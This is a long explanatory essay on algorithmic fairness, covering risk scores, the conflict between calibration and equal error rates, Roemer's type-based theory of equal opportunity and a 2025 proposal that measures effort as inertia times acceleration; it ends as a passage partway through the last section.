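# Algorithmic fairness under systemic disadvantage: representing barriers that hold people back despite their effort

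## How equal treatment can pass on earlier disadvantage

Algorithmic fairness is the study, by computer scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers, of what it means for a statistical model to treat people fairly. Much of it builds on the old principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The principle doesn't specify what makes two cases alike, and in practice cases are usually compared on whatever information happens to be on file.

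Two women apply for the same loan. Both are 30 and white, earn $45,000 a year, owe the same amount on their credit cards, and missed one payment three years ago. One grew up in a comfortable household, and her parents paid for college and covered her rent when she lost a job. The other grew up poor, started working at sixteen to help support her family, and had no financial help. She probably had to do much more to end up with the same application. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, call this the "identical CVs" problem.

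A lender's model must return the same prediction for two applicants with identical data. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes people with the same recorded features as "indistinguishable to the procedure", however much they differ in unrecorded ways.

### What a risk score measures

A risk score is a model's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, such as rearrest or default. To build one, developers collect past cases with known outcomes, choose which features to use (such as age, prior arrests or missed payments), and fit a formula that links those features to the outcome. In the simplest version, a new loan applicant's score is the fraction of people in the old data with the same features who defaulted. The lender or court then either sets a cut-off or gives the score to a person who decides.

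The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for US judges deciding whom to release before trial, uses nine factors to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent crime. APPR, the initiative that supports the tool, advises courts in *How the PSA Works* to combine the scores with a locally written table of release conditions. The developers began with 1.5 million cases, but APPR reports that they could use only about half. In the others, the data were incomplete or the person had stayed in jail and so could not miss court or be arrested while on release.

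Credit scores work in much the same way, and none of the factors in a FICO score, a common US credit score, would distinguish the two women. Payment history counts for 35% of the score and total debt for 30%, according to *Understanding credit scores*, a guide from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The rest depends on the age of the accounts, recent applications and the mix of loans.

Many variables in these models are proxies, recorded variables that stand in for unrecorded ones. For example, a judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the data record only whether police arrest him. Proxies are also why deleting race or sex from the data does so little. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that other variables still carry the same information indirectly.

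### The standard criteria

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and estimates each person's risk of default as either 10% or 60%. It approves those at 10% and rejects those at 60%. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 10%, approved | 80 people, 8 default | 40 people, 4 default |
| Score 60%, rejected | 20 people, 12 would default | 60 people, 36 would default |
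| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Rejected, among those who would repay | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Approved, among those who default | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. This lender's scores meet that requirement because one in ten people with a score of 10% defaults in both group A and group B, and the 60% score is equally accurate in both groups.

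Demographic parity requires average predictions or approval rates to be equal across groups. The lender does not meet this requirement, because it approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. To comply while still making 120 loans, it would have to approve 60 people from each group. It would then turn away 20 low-risk applicants from group A and accept 20 high-risk applicants from group B, 12 of whom would default.

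The lender also fails a test of equal error rates, which requires that people with the same outcome be misjudged equally often in both groups. Among those who would have repaid, it rejects 10% in group A and 40% in group B. The gap comes from the larger share of group B with high scores, not from a double standard, since everyone faced the same cut-off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats this as a general weakness of error rates as evidence of discrimination, because a rule with one threshold for everyone will usually fail the test when the groups' risks differ.

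Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a better model cannot solve the lender's problem unless its predictions are perfect. They define equal errors using average scores: people who repay should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who default. Let *p* be the share of a group that defaults, *x* the average score of its repayers and *y* the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, then *p* must be too, unless the scores are never wrong (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). Therefore, when groups have different default rates, imperfect scores cannot satisfy both calibration and equal errors, whether a person or a model assigns them.

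This is how both sides could be right about the numbers in the field's best-known dispute, which concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) recounts how ProPublica journalists found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defenders of the tool answered that its scores were calibrated.

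Credit scores show a similar conflict on a much larger scale. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for over 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, against 47% of white borrowers. By that test the score is too generous to Black borrowers. Yet Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports from the same project that among 25-year-olds with spotless repayment both before and after, Black consumers scored over 30 points lower on average than white consumers. (An earlier audit by the company behind the score had found no racial bias. It guessed race from ZIP codes, and Bakker and colleagues traced the discrepancy mainly to that proxy.)

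Individual fairness compares pairs of people rather than groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) require that the gap between two people's predictions be no larger than the distance between them, on an agreed measure of how similar they are for the task. In symbols, *D*(*Mx*, *My*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*), where *M* is the model, *d* is the distance between people *x* and *y*, and *D* is the gap between their predictions. If a regulator puts two applicants 0.05 apart, the model may give them approval chances of 70% and 74%, but not 70% and 80%.

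None of these criteria helps the woman who grew up poor. Demographic parity can raise approvals in a group that has faced more disadvantage, but it does not account for differences in disadvantage within the group, and she and her rival are of the same race and sex. Calibration and equal error rates compare predictions with recorded outcomes, without accounting for how either came about. If the distance used in individual fairness depends only on the file, individual fairness requires the two women to get the same score, because the distance between them is zero.

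Dwork and colleagues' definition can accommodate an adjustment for hardship, because its distance measure comes from outside the model. They note that a regulator or civil rights group could propose the measure, and that some college admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students. Someone still has to decide how many points to add, for whom and on what evidence, because the definition doesn't specify this.

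### Three ways a barrier enters the data

The right adjustment depends on whether the barrier distorted the record of a person's conduct, lowered their real ability to repay or comply, or discouraged them from trying.

Policing can distort the records that risk models learn from. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Suppose police there make an arrest for one offense in five, and elsewhere for one in ten. Two arrests then suggest about ten offenses for the person in the heavily policed neighborhood and about twenty for the other. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, the heavily policed person is less likely to offend. But a model trained to predict arrests, with neighborhood as an input, will give that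 person the higher score, because the score correctly reflects a greater chance of arrest even though the chance of offending is lower.

Their remedy is to leave out a feature when, among people whose other recorded features are the same, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. This helps only partly, because without the neighborhood the two people get equal scores, which is still too harsh on the one who offended less. The remedy also depends on how much people actually offend, which nobody can observe, so when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried it on 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county, they had to simulate the future offenses.

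The distortion does not always run in the expected direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined violent crimes known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. For robbery and assault, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where Black people made up more of the offenders. For murder and rape, the rates were similar. The paper also cites ample evidence that minorities face a greater risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses. Applying the same correction by race to every offense would therefore make some predictions worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. That seems too strong for violent crime, where victims' reports give a rough independent check,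 but it is hard to dispute for drug offenses.

A record can also contain less information about one group without being biased for or against it. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) gives the example of a test designed to screen men that is less informative about women. A decision-maker who knows that a measure is too low for one group can adjust for it, but no adjustment will supply missing information. The decision-maker has to collect more information about that group or ignore the extra detail available on everyone else.

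When a barrier has lowered someone's real ability to pay, their credit record contains no error to correct. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved between places at different ages, and estimate that childhood exposure to a place accounts for at least 52% of the differences in serious delinquency between hometowns. Adult income and wealth explain at most 10 to 35% of the gaps by race, parental income and hometown. Children do not choose where they grow up, so those from places with higher delinquency are at a disadvantage they did not cause. But the missed payments are real, and a lender that raised the scores of people from these places would predict default less accurately and make more loans that fail. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) note in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that banks need customers who will repay, and cannot stay in business with customers who would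 have repaid only in better circumstances. Help has to come either earlier, in childhood and early adulthood, or through a change in what the loan costs and who bears the loss if it fails. Such changes to the conditions around a decision, or to its consequences, are structural interventions.

Bohren and colleagues cite a 1993 model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, in which workers who expect employers to discriminate against them invest less in their skills because they expect no reward for training. Employers then meet less skilled applicants from that group and conclude that their beliefs were right, although the groups started out equal. Correcting applicants' records would not solve the problem, since their skills really are lower. A one-off bonus for today's applicants comes too late to change whether they trained. A credible change in how employers will treat people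 later could work, if people know about it before they decide whether to train.

A single barrier can affect a person's record, employment and effort. Heavy policing adds arrests to a person's record, an arrest can lead to them losing a job, and someone who expects to lose the next job too may stop looking.

### Discrimination, effort and circumstance

Economists usually look for direct discrimination, which is different treatment because of group membership itself, with everything else the decision-maker sees held fixed. One test is to send employers two résumés that are identical except for the name, which is typically white on one and typically Black on the other. Systemic discrimination is a disparity between equally qualified people that arises indirectly, through discrimination in other decisions. Whether two people count as equally qualified depends on the measure an auditor picks,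 which Bohren and colleagues call the reference qualification.

They illustrate the difference with the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs and applied the rule to Black and white employees alike, so there was no direct discrimination. But fewer Black employees had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in schooling, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. The Court ruled against the company. If the diploma had mattered for the job, the case would have been much harder, because the earlier discrimination would have produced a real difference in qualifications. Arif Khan and colleagues use the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's term "discrimination laundering" for this situation, in which an employer may not lawfully deny training by race but may reject people for lacking the training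 that others denied them.

Many proposals for representing such barriers rely on a distinction between circumstance and effort. A circumstance is a condition outside a person's control that affects their outcomes, such as childhood poverty. Effort is what a person does, within their control, to improve those outcomes. According to the philosophical view called luck egalitarianism, people's outcomes should reflect their effort and responsible choices, not their circumstances.

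Separating the effects of luck and effort is an attractive idea but hard to apply. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a child born into a circus family who has a gift for acrobatics and practices hard. The family notices and gives more coaching, and the child responds by practicing more. The child's skill comes from both luck and work, and no calculation can show how much each contributed. The same difficulty arises with a discouraged worker, whose low effort is partly a result of circumstance. The economist John Roemer avoids dividing a person's record into luck and effort by comparing people only with others of the same "type", meaning those who share their circumstances.

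## Roemer's method: comparing people who faced the same circumstances

John Roemer's theory of equal opportunity is a procedure for choosing public policies. Besides circumstance, effort and type, it uses the terms "objective" and "policy". The objective is the result people should have an equal chance to achieve, such as income or life expectancy. A policy is anything the state can change to affect how much of the objective people achieve.

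Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, gives an example in which the objective is people's wages, the circumstance is their parents' social and economic status, effort is how many years they stay in school, and the policy is how much the state spends per pupil in richer and poorer neighborhoods. Under an ideal policy, people who made the same effort would earn the same on average, whatever their parents' status.

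### Effort as rank within a type

Comparing years of school directly would not isolate effort, because children in poor neighborhoods leave school earlier partly for reasons they did not choose. Roemer therefore treats the whole distribution of effort within a type as a circumstance, since nobody decides how discouraging their type's schools are or how hard its other members work. He holds that people do control where they stand within that distribution, so he measures effort by rank among people of the same type.

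Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type, and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. Someone in the disadvantaged type whose effort is 1.25 has tried harder than everyone else in that type, but three quarters of people in the advantaged type have effort above 1.25.

Few data sets record effort, so Roemer further assumes that more effort always produces more of the objective, and that any difference between people of the same type under the same policy comes from effort. When the objective is income, a person's income rank within their type is then also their effort rank.

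Take two types of five people each, with these invented yearly incomes in thousands of dollars:

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A (disadvantaged) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Type B (advantaged) | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

The person earning 50 in type A and the person earning 100 in type B both rank fourth from the bottom of their type, so Roemer's method treats them as having made the same effort. The person earning 60 in type B ranks second from the bottom, so by this measure they tried less hard than the person earning 50 in type A, despite earning more.

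Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, gives a similar case comparing Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, with Jill, a Black woman from a disadvantaged one. If each is at the 60th percentile of income within their own type, Roemer considers their efforts equal, even if Jack spent many more hours studying. He adds that this makes sense only if there is a causal explanation of why Jill's circumstances made studying harder.

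Ranking people within types also protects against some distortions in records. For example, arrest counts are a poor way to compare people from a heavily policed neighborhood with people from elsewhere. If police treat all residents of the neighborhood alike, comparing residents only with each other removes most of the problem, because heavier policing raises everyone's count without systematically changing their order. This comparison does not help if police stop some residents more than others.

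### The rule for choosing a policy

Ideally, people at the same rank would get the same result in every type. A policy could achieve that by making everyone equally poor, so Roemer asks instead for the worst-off type at each rank to do as well as possible. The best policy for people at one rank is rarely the best for those at another, and his usual compromise is to average over the ranks. Let *v*(*t*, π, φ) be the result for people of type *t* at rank π under policy φ. The rule is to choose the φ that maximizes

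∫₀¹ minₜ *v*(*t*, π, φ) dπ.

For each policy, Roemer's method takes the lowest result among the types at each rank and averages these results over all ranks. It then selects the policy with the highest average.

Suppose the government in the example can keep its current policy, spend more on type A's schools, or guarantee a minimum income. The figures are again invented.

| Policy | Type A | Type B | Average of all ten | Roemer's average | Lowest income |
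|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Schools | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 30, 45, 60, 75, 90 | 58 | 56 | 28 |
| Minimum income | 32, 37, 42, 47, 52 | 36, 48, 60, 72, 84 | 51 | 42 | 32 |

A utilitarian, who wants the highest average income, would keep the current policy. Someone who cares only about the poorest individual, a position Roemer associates with the philosopher John Rawls, would choose the minimum income. Someone following Roemer's rule would choose the schools, which give the two types almost the same prospects at each rank, although the top earner in type A still makes three times as much as the bottom one.

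The rule can require very unequal spending when applied to real data. Roemer and Julian Betts studied American men who were 16 in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 per pupil a year in 1989 dollars. They sorted the men into four types by their parents' education and estimated how school spending affected wages at age 30. To equalize opportunities on the same budget, schools would have had to spend $5,360 on each pupil whose parents had the least education and $1,110 on each whose parents had the most. Average wages would have risen by 2.6%. The spending differences are this large because extra spending raised later wages only slightly in the data.

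A school or hospital can carry out such a policy without ranking anyone, whereas a risk score has to give each person a number. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer and Trannoy (2013) imagine a health ministry that wants rich and poor to have equal chances of a long life. In their example, both groups get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. The ministry chooses only how much to spend on each case of each disease. A utilitarian ministry would spend $1,915 on a cancer case and $10,571 on a tuberculosis case, while one following Roemer's rule would spend $686 and $13,027. Researchers need data on income and lifestyle from a sample of the population to calculate these amounts, but a doctor needs only the diagnosis to apply them.

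### Fairness criteria as views about what people deserve

Computer scientists have nevertheless applied the theory to such scores. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, treat the predictive model as the policy, and features people should not have to answer for, such as race, as the circumstances. They replace effort with what a person deserves, given the things that person is accountable for. If *a* is the benefit someone actually gets and *d* is what they deserve, their advantage under the model is *u* = *a* − *d*, which can be negative. Equal opportunity requires equally deserving people to have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their group.

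The version that Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian treats people as equally deserving if they reach the same absolute level of effort. The luck egalitarian version follows Roemer and compares people at the same rank within their group. Suppose education measures effort and gender is the circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob the same job prospects. The luck egalitarian version pairs Alice with Ben, since each ranks first among applicants of their gender, and Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice.

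Heidari and colleagues then show that four common criteria follow from different choices of *a* and *d*:

| Criterion | What a person deserves | What benefits them | Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same as everyone else | The size of the error | Rawlsian |
| Equal error rates | Their actual outcome | The prediction | Rawlsian |
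| Predictive value parity | Their prediction | Their actual outcome | Luck egalitarian |

Predictive value parity is a weaker version of calibration. It requires that, among people with the same prediction, the outcome occurs equally often in each group.

The table makes the moral assumptions easier to dispute. A lender that equalizes error rates assumes everyone who would default is equally undeserving of a loan, whether they gambled the money away or lost their job in a recession. Equalizing accuracy treats errors that help a person the same as errors that hurt them. A lender that uses predictive value parity assumes people are responsible for their risk, whatever happens later. That can be reasonable. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers alike whether or not they crash, because the crash is partly luck.

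Heidari and colleagues also use the table to reinterpret the proof that calibration and equal error rates conflict. They argue that the two criteria rest on different views of what people deserve, and that a decision-maker therefore seldom has a moral reason to want both. This interpretation is helpful, but it doesn't show which view is right.

The luck egalitarian label for predictive value parity is less convincing. The proof treats a yes-or-no prediction as having only two ranks, "approved" and "rejected", which mean the same in every group. But the lender in the earlier example satisfied predictive value parity, since one in ten approved borrowers defaulted in each group, while approving 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The middle-ranked person in group A therefore got a loan, and the middle-ranked person in group B did not. Roemer would say these two made the same effort, but the criterion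 doesn't compare them.

Arif Khan and colleagues object to the Rawlsian label too. Rawls wanted equally talented and motivated children to have the same chances to develop their abilities. By the time a model scores an adult, it is too late to provide those chances. They also argue that mathematical proofs can hide the moral choice from the people who have to make it.

Heidari and colleagues propose their own measure, the average benefit of the worst-off group. Roemer mentions this as an alternative to his usual rule, and the two can give different results. If type A's two members get 10 and 50 and type B's get 30 and 30, both types average 30, so the new measure gives 30. Roemer's usual rule averages the lower figures at each rank, 10 and 30, and gives 20. In a test that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities, a method designed to equalize errors did so, but left the disadvantaged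 group much worse off than using the new measure did. The formulas for how predictions benefit each community were invented for the illustration, so the result shows only that the choice of measure can matter a great deal. Because the new measure averages over a whole group, it needs no information about effort. It can favor a disadvantaged group, but it can't identify the members who tried hardest.

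### Who chooses the circumstances

Roemer leaves the list of circumstances to each society. He sees the theory as a tool for finding policies that fit a society's own beliefs about responsibility, not a moral theory of what those beliefs should be. This avoids the problem of free will, but a society that disadvantages a group may also be slow to recognize the disadvantage as a circumstance, and the theory has no way to correct this.

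The choice can change the answer completely. When Betts and Roemer used only parents' education to define types, their school policy barely affected racial inequality. Black men made up 38.1% of the lowest-paid fifth in the actual data, and would still have made up 35.3%. Betts and Roemer then defined types by race as well as parents' education:

| Type | Spending per pupil |
|---|---|
| Black, parents with more than 10 years of school | $16,260 |
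| Black, parents with 10 years or less | $8,840 |
| White, parents with 12 years or less | $2,610 |
| White, parents with more than 12 years | $679 |

This time the average wage would fall by 2%. Black pupils with less educated parents would get less money than those with more educated parents because, judging by the data, extra spending would raise their wages very little. Under this rule, money goes where it most raises the lowest results, which is not always where the disadvantage is greatest.

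The best tax rate also depends on which circumstances are counted. Roemer and his collaborators calculated the income tax that would best equalize opportunities in several countries. When they defined types by parents' education, the best marginal rate for the Netherlands was 47%, below the actual 53%. When they added IQ as a circumstance, the best rate rose to 70%.

Philosophers disagree about harder cases, such as a child who grows up poor, struggles in an underfunded school and comes to dislike education. According to Roemer and Trannoy, G. A. Cohen would not hold that person responsible for earning a low wage as a result, while Ronald Dworkin presumably would, if the person identifies with that dislike. Roemer's view of childhood is closer to Cohen's. He argues people are not responsible for anything they did before an "age of consent", which might be 16, so everything in their lives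 up to then counts as circumstance. A court that accepted this would have to treat an arrest at 14 as part of a defendant's circumstances, even if the arrest predicts later ones.

Roemer does not count everything with a physical cause as a circumstance. When a collaborator suggested adding brain scans to a study of opportunity, Roemer refused. He holds people responsible for actions they chose calmly and consciously, and believes that every action, responsible or not, has a matching brain state. A correlation between a brain state and an action is therefore no reason to excuse anyone. Excusing someone would require a causal theory of why they acted as they did.

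### Types that are too coarse or too small

If a circumstance is missing from the list, the method counts its effects as effort. Suppose the two lowest earners in type A, who earn 20 and 30, spent their teens caring for a sick parent. If young carers become a separate type, the person who earns 30 moves from second to last in type A to the top of the new type, without having done anything differently.

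Roemer calls attributing everything unexplained to effort a politically conservative assumption, since it makes his policies less generous to disadvantaged types than they should be. Because of this assumption, studies of this kind usually give a minimum for the share of inequality that comes from circumstances. Roemer and Trannoy report that one Swedish study sorted men into 1,152 types and traced between 15.3% and 18.7% of income inequality to social circumstances such as parents' income and education. An Italian study used only parents' education, sex and region, and still found about 20%. Italy's true figure is probably higher, since sorting people into finer types would have revealed more of the effect of circumstances.

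Finer types need more data. In Roemer's example, sex, race, and rural or urban background have two values each, and parents' income and IQ have four each, which makes 2³ × 4² = 128 types. In a population of about a million, each type has some 8,000 members on average, enough to trust the ranks. A lender with 5,000 applicants would have about 39 per type. With the Swedish study's 1,152 types, it would have about four, and the difference between ranking first and second within a type could easily be chance.

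If types are defined too narrowly, each person ends up in a type of their own. Everyone then has the same rank within their type, so no differences can be attributed to effort. Types can also be too broad, and researchers cannot tell from the data where to stop dividing them. Roemer accepts that at some point they have to rely on intuition.

### When the same rank hides different efforts

The philosopher David Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, doubts that people at the same rank have tried equally hard. He imagines two students near the bottom of their types. One attends a top private school and has plenty of support, but is idle. The other lives in a town with high unemployment and crime, and is more aware than her classmates of how little awaits her after graduation. She sees no point in working when the best she can hope for is a mediocre future. Roemer's measure gives both students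 the same low mark for effort, even though the second student is hopeless about her future rather than lazy.

Ranking corrects for despair that affects a whole type equally, because it lowers everyone's results and leaves the order unchanged. It doesn't correct for despair that some members of a type feel more than others. (Hiring experiments discussed later test whether the expectation of discrimination lowers effort.) The same is true of danger. If the walk to evening classes is equally unsafe for everyone in a neighborhood, the ranks can still be used to compare effort. If a gang threatens only some of them, those who stay home for safety will seem to have tried less.

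Rank also doesn't reflect how far apart people's earnings are. Suppose most of a type has given up and its five members earn 20, 21, 22, 23 and 60. The person earning 23 ranks fourth from the bottom, like the person earning 100 in type B. The two therefore count as having tried equally hard, even though the person earning 23 made barely more than members of their type who had given up.

Luck causes a similar problem within types. Jenkins gives the example of a child who happens to see the astronomer Carl Sagan on television and becomes fascinated by science. If that leads to a better career, Roemer's measure counts the whole gain as effort. Roemer conceded in 2002 that his method could not distinguish luck from effort, and he has more recently advised measuring more circumstances. Jenkins replies that accounting for every such accident would shrink each type to a single person. He also questions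 whether a state should sort people by how well they cope with injustice, even if it had the data to do so.

Another critic, Mathias Risse, pointed out that a person's rank depends on how hard others in the type work, which that person can't control. Roemer answered that other people's efforts are arbitrary from each person's point of view, but that person's own effort is not. Jenkins accepts this answer, which does show that people can change their rank by trying harder. But their rank still depends partly on others, since a student whose classmates all start studying more will fall behind without having changed.

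Roemer's general defense is that philosophers hold social science to an ideal standard, while policy makers only need results that are approximately right. This defense works well for a school budget. Some pupils will be luckier or more discouraged than others of their type, but the budget depends on the type's overall results, so misjudging a few pupils makes little difference. The defense works much less well for bail or a mortgage, where the misjudged student in Jenkins's example would suffer the full effect of the error. Measuring an individual's effort probably requires something other than rank, and one attempt is a 2025 formula that treats disadvantage as inertia.

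### How much effort should earn

Even with perfect types and ranks, someone has to decide how much more people should get for trying harder. Roemer and Trannoy admit they have "no theory of the proper rewards to effort". They reject Aristotle's suggestion that rewards should be proportional to effort, because the result would depend on the units used to measure effort. Someone who works twice as many hours as another person may not have twice as many years of school.

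They therefore allow other ways of averaging the lowest results. If θ(π) is the result of the worst-off type at rank π, a society can maximize

(∫₀¹ θ(π)^*p* dπ)^(1/*p*),

where *p* is at most 1. At *p* = 1 this is Roemer's usual rule. Lower values give more weight to people at low ranks, and as *p* falls toward minus infinity only the very lowest result matters. In the example with three policies, the schools policy beats the minimum income by 56 to 42 when *p* = 1 and by 48 to 41 when *p* = −1. At *p* = −10 the minimum income wins, by 37 to 33. Both policies leave type A behind type B at every rank, so the switch comes entirely from how much inequality a society will accept between people who tried hard and people who did not. Roemer and Trannoy think that other values have to settle this. One they mention is Cohen's idea of community, which very large differences in income could undermine.

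The interests of the people whom applicants would serve also matter. Roemer would not equalize opportunities for short players to join professional basketball teams, because there are few players and millions of fans. He would weigh both merit and opportunity in medical school admissions, but only merit in the exams that license surgeons, since a bad decision would harm patients. He says that if admitting more disadvantaged students to medical school turned out to make surgery worse, the compensation would have to start earlier in life.

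## Effort as force: a 2025 formula that treats disadvantage as inertia

Roemer's method ranks people within a type, so it doesn't require a direct measure of effort. Nguyen and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Maryland, propose such a measure. Their formula gives each person an effort score based on how their record has changed over time and how strongly society has held them back. The team takes the formula from physics, for reasons drawn from philosophy.

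### Force or energy

*Towards a Definition of Efforts* (2017), by the philosopher Olivier Massin, compares two accounts of effort. On the energy account, making an effort means using some of a limited resource, such as calories or attention, to reach a goal. On the force account, it means exerting a force to reach a goal while something resists. When someone lifts a pumpkin, their effort is the energy they use on the first account and the force they exert against the pumpkin's weight on the second. Both accounts require a goal, so a muscle cramp is not an effort.

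Massin believes the force and energy accounts of effort pick out the same cases, just as physicists can write classical mechanics in terms of either forces or energy and get the same predictions. He still considers force more basic, for reasons that Nguyen and colleagues apply to courts and lenders.

His main reason is that people ordinarily think of effort as a struggle against something, whereas the energy account replaces resistance with cost. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer force for systemic discrimination, because discrimination resists a person's attempts to get ahead.

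Massin also objects that the energy account makes effort tiring by definition, when experiments should establish how effort and fatigue are linked. He imagines a being with unlimited energy who grimaces with effort while lifting heavy weights but never gets tired. For an auditor, this means that a person can deserve credit for effort without evidence of exhaustion, which court and credit files don't contain anyway.

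The last reason concerns praise. People admire effort partly because it is unpleasant. Massin suggests that they value persistence against opposition, which is easy to describe in terms of force but hard in terms of spending. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of someone who grew up poor and still raised their income.

These arguments work best for physical effort, where the forces are real. In *Efforts and their Feelings*, Bermúdez and Massin name non-physical effort as one of two main challenges for the force account. They think meeting this challenge would require a general theory of forces that also covered desires, social norms and economic incentives, and nobody has produced one. Nguyen and colleagues accept that human effort is not literally a force, and call the comparison a "productive metaphor" that should prompt debate about how to measure effort.

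### From Newton's law to an effort score

Massin gives no equation, so Nguyen and colleagues borrow Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*. The net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration, so a loaded cart needs a harder push than an empty one to pick up speed at the same rate. In the metaphor, mass becomes inertia, a number standing for how strongly society holds a person back, and acceleration becomes improvement in the person's record. Effort is then

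*E* = *m* × *a*.

If two people improve equally and one has three times the inertia, the formula credits that person with three times the effort.

Inertia should reflect only conditions outside a person's control. Nguyen and colleagues give inherited disability as one example, but note that such data are private and hard to quantify. Their other example is growing up below the poverty line. They cite research that links childhood poverty to lower adult earnings and more convictions for violent crime. This is good evidence that childhood poverty matters, but it doesn't show whether growing up poor should double a person's inertia or multiply it by ten.

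Acceleration is harder to define than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues take a person whose yearly income rises from $60,000 to $90,000 and then to $100,000. In thousands of dollars:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Change in yearly income | | +30 | +10 |
| Total earned since the start | 60 | 150 | 250 |
| Change in the total | | +90 | +100 |

Acceleration is the change in the rate of change. If someone earns 60, 90 and then 100 over three years, their yearly income rises by 30 and then by 10, so its acceleration is 10 − 30 = −20. That would mean negative effort, even though their income rose every year. The running total of their income rises by 90 and then by 100, so its acceleration is 100 − 90 = +10. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add up income, or arrests, before calculating acceleration.

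This works because yearly income is the rate at which a person's total earnings grow. In the metaphor, a person's position is everything they have earned so far, their speed is their yearly income, and their acceleration is their latest raise. But the fix ignores the first raise. Someone who earned 90, 90 and 100 would get the same +10, and someone who earned 60, 90 and 85 would get −5 even though their income rose by 25 overall.

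More years of data do not solve this. With four yearly incomes *x*₁ to *x*₄, there are two accelerations, and Nguyen and colleagues average them:

½[(*x*₃ − *x*₂) + (*x*₄ − *x*₃)] = ½(*x*₄ − *x*₂).

The third year cancels out and the first is not used, so the score depends only on the second and fourth years. A single bad year can change a person's score completely or not at all, depending on when it falls. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could make an unfair model look fair through its choice of time steps or measure of inertia.

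The formula has another problem when a record gets worse. If two people's incomes fall by 10 and their inertias are 1 and 3, their efforts are −10 and −30, so the more disadvantaged person gets the lower score. Nguyen and colleagues want the more disadvantaged person to score higher whenever two people's records change equally. They therefore pass acceleration through the function σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵃ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. No change becomes 0.5, a large rise becomes nearly 1, and a large fall nearly 0. The score is *E* = *m* × σ(*a*) for income and *E* = *m* × [1 − σ(*a*)] for arrests, where a rise is bad.

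The function keeps the scores positive, but it gives inertia a lot of influence. Suppose inertia is 1 for a woman who grew up poor and one third for a man who did not, and measure income in units of $10,000, as Nguyen and colleagues do. If her yearly income falls by $10,000 a year, her effort is σ(−1) = 0.27. If his rises by $10,000 a year, his effort is lower, at σ(1)/3 = 0.24. He can never score above one third, however fast his income rises. These results might be defensible if there were evidence that her inertia was three times his.

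### Effort in the two fairness criteria

Nguyen and colleagues measure what people have already done and use the resulting score in two fairness criteria, one for individuals and one for groups. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) instead measures how much a rejected applicant would still have to change to win approval.

The individual criterion keeps Dwork and colleagues' rule that the gap between two people's predictions must not exceed the distance between them. Nguyen and colleagues define that distance as

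*d*(*i*, *j*) = √(α[*E*(*i*) − *E*(*j*)]² + (1 − α)[*S*(*i*) − *S*(*j*)]²),

where *E* is effort, *S* is the person's total income or arrests over the period, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much effort counts. They present this as one option among many.

Suppose the two women with identical loan applications also had identical incomes in earlier years. Their totals are equal, so a distance based only on totals would be zero. If their efforts are 0.6 for the woman who grew up poor and 0.2 for the other, and α is 0.5, the distance becomes √(0.5 × 0.4²) = 0.28, and their predicted risks may differ by up to 28 percentage points.

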